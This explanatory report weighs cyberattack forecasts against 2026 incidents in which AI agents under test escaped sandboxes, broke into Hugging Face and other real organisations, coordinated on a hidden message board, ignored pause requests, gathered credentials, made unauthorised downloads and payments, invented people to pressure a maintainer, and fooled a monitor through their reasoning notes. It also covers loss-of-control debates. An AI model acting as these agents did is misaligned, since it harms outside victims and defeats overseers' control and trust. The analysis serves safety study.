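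The explanation fits the NSA well and is plausible for the banks, but it fits the two largest failures less well. Segal listed Microsoft's outage among those caused by patching. Microsoft did not at first explain what its July fix was for, so it could have been for a flaw that AI found. But the company installed the fix gradually over several weeks, which doesn't suggest a rush. The air traffic failure began with new cables. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained to ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything", and that was still true of several of the outages in late November.

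### A failed warning, a successful defence or a new kind of harm

Nobody attacked, so the outages don't show that the 2026 warnings of AI-assisted attacks were right. They don't show that the warnings were wrong either, because the warnings were about the coming months, and most of that time was still ahead.

Senator Mark Warner saw the failures as side effects of a successful defence, "the unintended consequences of efforts to make our systems safer". This could well be true of the NSA's outage. Showing that the patches were worth the disruption would require knowing which attacks they prevented, and as with the year 2000 problem, there is no otherwise identical country that left its computers alone to compare with. But researchers have a better test than they did in 2000, because organisations install patches at different speeds. They can compare how often break-ins and outages occurred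 at organisations that patched within days and at those that waited for months. If the slow group suffered few break-ins, much of the hurry was unnecessary.

The third reading is that AI has created a new kind of harm, in which the defence does the damage, but a security update also caused the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which AI had no known part. Such failures may become more frequent if AI keeps finding flaws faster than engineers can test the repairs. Fear of retaliation can't limit this harm, because it needs no enemy or motive, but the harm is still limited by how easily it can be reversed. Microsoft's email returned within a day and the planes flew again the same evening, because the people who had caused the failures were also trying to end them.

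These readings can apply to different outages in the same week. The evidence for the second reading is strongest in the NSA's case, and the FAA's failure has no clear connection to AI.

### The cryptography statement

On 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. Software patches alone may not fix the weaknesses quickly. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both now plan to finish their own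 move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

An ordinary flaw affects one program and its maker can fix it, but a cryptographic algorithm may be part of thousands of products from different makers, including devices that nobody updates, and replacing it can take years. If an attacker found a weakness in the algorithm and could use it in practice, many organisations would be exposed at once, and good backups would not help them keep secrets or recognise forged messages. A shared weakness of this kind could make the next large loss much worse than past ones.

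The public can't judge how near that danger is, because the details are secret. But two competitors reached the result separately, and Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. The statement is strong evidence that AI can now supply a kind of mathematical skill that very few attackers ever had, but it is not a forecast of an attack.

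### Two warnings to score

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations wrote in an open letter on 27 August 2026 that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks threatened companies and institutions such as hospitals, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

A mild version of this warning came true when AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn. This was not hard to predict, because such attacks had begun by the time the letter came out. The FBI later traced malicious use of ARTEX to August or earlier. The phrase "limited window" is too vague to test the more alarming version, in which attackers do serious harm to hospitals and other institutions. A fair test would need a date and an amount of harm, such as whether an AI-assisted attack had made a large hospital group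 turn away emergency patients for a week by the end of August 2027. Ransomware gangs did comparable damage before they had AI agents, so the test would also need evidence that the attackers could not have done this much harm without AI.

Attar and Habib are much more exact. They wrote on 13 November that Bridgewater was managing money on the basis of a "one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". Their estimate has a probability and a deadline, 13 November 2027, and few of the cyber warnings since 1991 had either.

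The warning of a cyberattack that destabilises the world economy lacks a threshold for what would count. NotPetya cost about $10 billion without doing so, so the attack would have to be clearly worse. One reasonable threshold would be a single attack or coordinated campaign that costs at least $50 billion by two independent estimates, or that stops ordinary payments across a large economy for three days. Counting the people who lose a service would not be enough, because the attack on Kyivstar cut off about 24 million mobile phone customers and Ukraine's economy kept going. The threshold should also explicitly exclude failures without an attacker, because Attar and Habib open their report with the Microsoft outage as an example of disruption that they expect to become more common.

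A chance of one in three is high compared with the past. If it applied every year, it would mean about 0.4 such attacks a year, while 30 years without a cyber catastrophe suggest an upper limit of 0.1 catastrophes a year. An economically destabilising attack could fall short of a catastrophe, but no cyberattack has destabilised a large economy either. The forecast is therefore reasonable only to someone who thinks, as Attar and Habib do, that AI has made such attacks several times as likely. They point to a steep rise in recorded incidents and in the share that victims and investigators attribute to AI, although such counts also rise when people start looking for AI.

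A year without such an attack would be only weak evidence against these forecasts. Bridgewater puts the chance of an attack by the deadline at 33%, while a sceptic might put it at 3%. If no attack happens, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 97% chance and Bridgewater 67%, which favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.4. An attack would favour Bridgewater by a factor of 11.

Unlike a security vendor, Bridgewater loses money if it prepares for the wrong future, which is a reason to take the number seriously. But an investor that has already bought protection against a crash gains when others start to fear one. Being unprepared for a crash could also cost it far more than unneeded protection, so it may prefer a high estimate, and the figure may partly reflect that caution.

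### Physical damage and motive as remaining limits

The sceptics' best argument is that AI systems improve at hacking through repeated practice, which is much harder to get on physical infrastructure. A model can attack a copy of a program thousands of times and learn at once whether each attempt worked, but nobody has a spare copy of a running refinery or a national grid. The attackers in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia failed when their commands reached real protective equipment, and breaking in faster would not have helped them. A simulator could partly replace practice on the real plant, but only if the attacker knows the plant well enough to build an accurate one.

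Sceptics can also point out that the groups investigators have identified using AI tools were mostly spies and thieves, who need their victims' systems to keep working. Governments with the skill to do more damage still have their old reasons for restraint. On this view, AI increases the scale and cost of the theft, espionage and repairable disruption that Clapper predicted in 2015, without making them catastrophic.

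The record is too short to confirm this. Investigators have traced malicious use of ARTEX back only to August, and four months without a catastrophe is compatible with almost any future rate of catastrophes. Most of the attackers did not try to destroy anything, so the break-ins are also weak evidence of what would happen if they tried.

The argument about physical damage is the stronger of the two, because it applies to attackers who want to kill as well as to those who want money. An AI-assisted attack would weaken it by getting past the protective equipment at a plant the attackers had not spent months studying. The boil-water notices in a few American towns still fall far short of such an attack.

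## Harm from AI agents without an attacker

Lack of motive limits attacks by people, but an AI system could cause a disaster while working on a harmless task, or because its training gave it aims that nobody intended. This could happen even if every government and criminal gang wanted to avoid it. Fear of retaliation may explain much of why cyberattacks have been less destructive than predicted, but it would not prevent a disaster of this kind.

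An AI agent pursuing a goal could cause harm that nobody intended, as a faulty software update can, and could also try another route when people block the one it was using, as a human attacker does. This was mostly a theoretical worry until July and August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that agents had taken hostile action against real organisations or people during tests. The testers had asked the agents to hack, but only as part of an exercise.

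### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this.

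The agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% came from this unsolved group. They looked for solutions elsewhere. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for that reason. OpenAI's program did not check for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

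The agents also cooperated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had set them to work separately. At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and that 700 joined the attack. OpenAI also found that some agents refused to join and wrote that the attack was unethical. The outside study covered little beyond that week and did not check OpenAI's account of the damage or of the company's response.

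The first message dated from 12 May. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access later that month, but the people who handled a related server failure in early July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned only about a week after the breach that its own agents were responsible.

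The known harm was the loss of confidential information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, fully controlled at least one, and copied four private collections of code. They could also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

### The break-ins at Anthropic's tests

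OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. The company found six in which its models had broken into three real organisations. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

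In the case with the most serious effects, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious program in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company whose infrastructure the model then entered. A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

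The earliest of these cases dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed and which had taken about seven months to discover. A wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious. An OpenAI model carried out a similar break-in during tests by Irregular, also after a configuration mistake, and OpenAI reported no known effect beyond the affected website's own data.

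### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July.

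Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the other 44. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

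Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but warned that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's rate of one in five is far higher than the six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) that Anthropic first reported. AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful break-ins, and all its agents had a hard task and an open connection. Neither figure estimates how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

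### Faulty tests or a predicted failure

Much about these incidents suggests that the tests were at fault. The testers told the agents to hack and ran them without the protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later added the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders. If bad tests are the whole explanation, the remedy is to seal the test environment and state clearly what is off limits.

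Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour differs from what its developers want. It changed its mind after experiments with the Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly written in its working notes that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the run from various points and made it clearer to the model that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the proof was unambiguous.

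Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw single pieces of evidence from the run, without the surrounding context, were much more likely to judge the systems real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue. The open connection let the model reach real companies, but it doesn't explain why the model carried on despite evidence that they were real.

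Bad tests also only partly explain the other two cases. AISI found that some agents went outside the exercise even though they had the instructions to solve it properly. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own, and that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

Some of this behaviour happened outside hacking tests. By October, OpenAI's public list of misbehaviour had 19 entries, most of them from May or June and discovered months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent on a research task that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after being refused access. Another agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use.

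Researchers had long predicted that a system trained to reach goals would tend to collect access and resources, because these help with almost any goal. OpenAI saw some agents gather passwords and access for the group when their own tasks did not need them. According to Forlini, Yoshua Bengio suspects that the scoring programs used in training rewarded successful cheating and so made it more common.

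An Anthropic experiment supports that suspicion. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face situation and tested eight of its ordinary models, none of which attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs. This is one variant in one simulation, but it shows that rewarding cheating can lead a model to attack.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. People who warn about loss of control mostly expect machines to pursue an assigned goal by means that nobody wanted, not to develop a hatred of humans. A badly designed test is a likely place for that behaviour to appear first. The fact that the agents were only trying to finish their tasks therefore does not rebut the warning.

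The incidents still fall far short of the predicted disaster. Nobody is known to have died or lost an essential service, and a human criminal with the same access could have done much more damage. No model copied itself to outside computers in the three cases Anthropic first reported. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to avoid oversight. OpenAI responded to its own cases by stopping the test runs. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the scoring program but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The British agent with the invented identities, however, was plainly trying to deceive people.

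The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful products. It is hard to believe that all three cases were stunts, because Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI knew the cause, and AISI has no models to sell.

### The two risks compared

The table compares a cyber Pearl Harbor with loss of control. The entries for loss of control are less certain because they partly describe systems that do not exist yet.

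| Feature | Cyber Pearl Harbor | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who must intend harm | A state, group or person | Nobody, though people must build and run the system |
| What deters it | Retaliation, arrest, damage at home | Threats don't reach the software, but penalties can reach its developers |
| How it scales | With skilled people and preparation time | With computing power |
| Whether copies fail together | Victims share software flaws, but attackers decide separately | Copies of a model share the same faults |
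| Whether it can be undone | Usually within hours or weeks, unless equipment breaks | Yes so far; perhaps not if a system could resist repair |
| How fast the hazard changes | Mostly over years | With each new model, often within months |
| Whether small failures give warning | Partly, since attackers hide their plans | Yes for present systems; less if a system learned to hide its aims |

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted their agents to attack outsiders, which is the best evidence that such harm can happen without human intent. But people chose the tasks, connected the computers and overlooked the early signs, so the incidents also resemble industrial accidents, which companies can make rarer through inspections and rules. This is only partly reassuring, because carelessness is far more common than the desire to black out a country.

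Threatening an AI agent with retaliation is pointless unless it has something to lose and takes the threat into account. Its developer does have something to lose. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission can fine companies up to 3% of yearly sales. The incidents have also delayed OpenAI, which paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold. But the European law exempts research, and legal experts doubt that the law covers what happened during tests. Penalties also deter only people who see the danger coming, and the managers who handled OpenAI's July server failure did not see it.

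An AI developer can add agents much faster than an intelligence service can train hackers. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board shared discoveries and divided up the work, which made them more capable together than any one was alone. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. All of them ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and could switch off. The agents behind most of the activity also used exceptionally large amounts of computing, which gives whoever pays for it a chance to notice. Both safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, which run outside the developer's control.

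Shared faults change the pattern of failures even when the average stays the same. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are running, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the chances are independent, about one copy misbehaves on a typical day, and 100 practically never misbehave at once. If a single situation triggers the same fault in every copy, then on average no copies misbehave on 999 days out of 1,000, and all of them misbehave on the remaining day. The average is one a day in both cases, but only independent failures would give people regular small warnings.

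The Hugging Face breach falls somewhere between these extremes. More than half of the agents on the board joined the attack, partly because they read one another's messages, while others declined. Shared faults also have an advantage, since a developer can fix every copy it controls by correcting the model, which isn't possible with human hackers.

The damage from the 2026 incidents was mostly reversible, as it is after most cyberattacks. OpenAI replaced passwords and locked away the research model, although nobody can take back leaked data. People who fear a permanent loss of control imagine instead a system that keeps copies of itself in many places and resists repair. OpenAI's agents did something faintly similar when they rebuilt their message board on the day the company finished rebuilding the server. But they did not know how to stay active once OpenAI stopped their runs, or at least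 did not try. A system that resisted repair would need electricity and computers, and its owners would probably use other AI systems against it.

AISI's experience shows how quickly the hazard can change. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The hazard can also fall. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, though the newer models may have noticed that the situation was artificial. A lower rate does not guarantee less harm overall, because three times as many agents at a 30% rate would produce slightly more incidents than the original number at 80%.

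Small failures have been more useful as warnings about AI than about cyberattacks. A power company that repels an intruder rarely learns what the intruder planned, whereas Anthropic could replay its incidents and change one detail at a time. All three organisations tightened their tests afterwards. But OpenAI had missed its first warning in May, and some tools for catching the next one are weak. One Anthropic monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's notes led it to treat nothing as real. Without the notes, it flagged about half.

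Small failures serve as warnings only if systems fail openly. A system that knew it was being watched could behave well until nobody could stop it, so its good record would be misleading. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that outside observers would not see its answers. This is weak evidence that systems behave differently when watched, and it could have other explanations.

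### Certain doom or a normal technology

Yudkowsky and Soares think that small failures will not teach people enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its goals, and that nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who liked energy-rich food. Because those people acquired a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for energy, they later invented calorie-free sweeteners.

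They argue that a superintelligent system would therefore end up with aims that match its training only loosely. Whatever those aims were, the system would take the resources it needed and stop anyone from interfering, and people would die as a side effect. They can't say how this would happen, but they compare it to a beginner playing the best chess program, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. In their view, engineers normally learn from disasters, but no one would survive to learn from the failure of a system powerful enough to kill everyone. They conclude that governments should ban the development of superintelligence worldwide.

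Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who examined the election deepfakes, reject this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes can kill. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do little unless people give it access and authority, which they can withhold until it has proved reliable. They think developers can control AI without perfecting its aims by limiting what it can access, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs, as engineers already do with other machinery.

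They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that people do not know whether the danger exists, unlike car crashes, which insurers can count. They therefore prefer policies that make society more resilient whichever view is right. They also warn that drastic restrictions could concentrate AI in a few hands and create new points of failure.

The 2026 incidents fit part of each account. Training had produced behaviour that OpenAI did not ask for and did not understand at the time, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Ordinary precautions also worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A routine security alert exposed the British agents, and the software library's automatic checks removed Mythos 5's program. OpenAI calculates that its existing monitoring, which was not switched on for those tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

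That last detail is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the safeguards existed and a leading company had not used them. Slow adoption by hospitals or power companies made no difference either, because the agents caused trouble inside laboratories, in some cases before the company had released the model. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the damage was small and that the companies have since improved their safeguards, which is how other industries became safer.

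The incidents do even less to support the certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title. Agents that misjudged a scoring program for days and obstructed one another's work are not close to defeating humanity. The step from such agents to a system nobody could stop depends on future abilities, and so does the claim that people will get only one attempt. If systems improve gradually and fail in increasingly serious but survivable ways, people will get many attempts. Carlsmith accepted much of the same reasoning, but his estimates stayed far below certainty.

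A likelihood ratio gives some idea of how far the incidents should move an undecided reader. Suppose, for illustration, that the reader gave the Yudkowsky and Soares view a 10% chance at the start of 2026. That view made incidents like these 90% likely within the year, while the normal-technology view, which also expects accidents, made them 40% likely. The probability of the alarming view rises to

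(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 20%.

That is a real change, but it leaves the reader four times as confident in the calmer view.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, before the incidents, found that existing systems had some early forms of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. It reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may choose useless measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

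The report raised the concern that models had become better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them, so a good result might mean little. The Anthropic cases were partly the reverse, because Mythos 5 treated the real world as a test and behaved worse as a result. Both problems make test results a poor guide to what a model will do elsewhere.

### A danger with no record of its own

The failed cyber warnings are partly relevant to the danger of losing control of a highly capable AI system, although some people argue that they are irrelevant because this has never happened. If attackers held back in some years because they feared a war, the lack of a catastrophe in those years is no evidence about an AI agent without that fear.

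The record is useful evidence about AI agents to the extent that cyber catastrophes have been absent because they are hard to cause. Protective relays and staff who can close breakers by hand obstruct software as much as they obstruct a Russian officer. An agent about as skilled as the hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid should run into similar trouble. A far more capable agent might not, and the record of human hackers can't rule that out, however many years it covers.

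The record of capable agents covers only about a year, since the earliest of these break-ins dates from January 2026. The lack of a longer record is not evidence of either safety or danger, and most reasons for expecting a catastrophe are arguments about future systems.

Developers have begun to build a record by publishing their incidents. The record would be more useful if they also counted test runs in the same way, as Anthropic's and AISI's very different rates show. Even a complete count of small incidents might reveal little about large ones. Suppose that agents harm at least one organisation 20 times a year, and that incidents become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in the number of organisations harmed. An incident that harms at least 100,000 organisations would then happen about once in 5,000 years. If incidents became only three times rarer at each step, one that large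 would happen about once in 12 years.

A few years of small incidents would be too little data to reliably tell those two patterns apart. The calculation also assumes that large failures have the same causes as small ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption because they expect the worst failure to come from a system that had given people no reason to worry.
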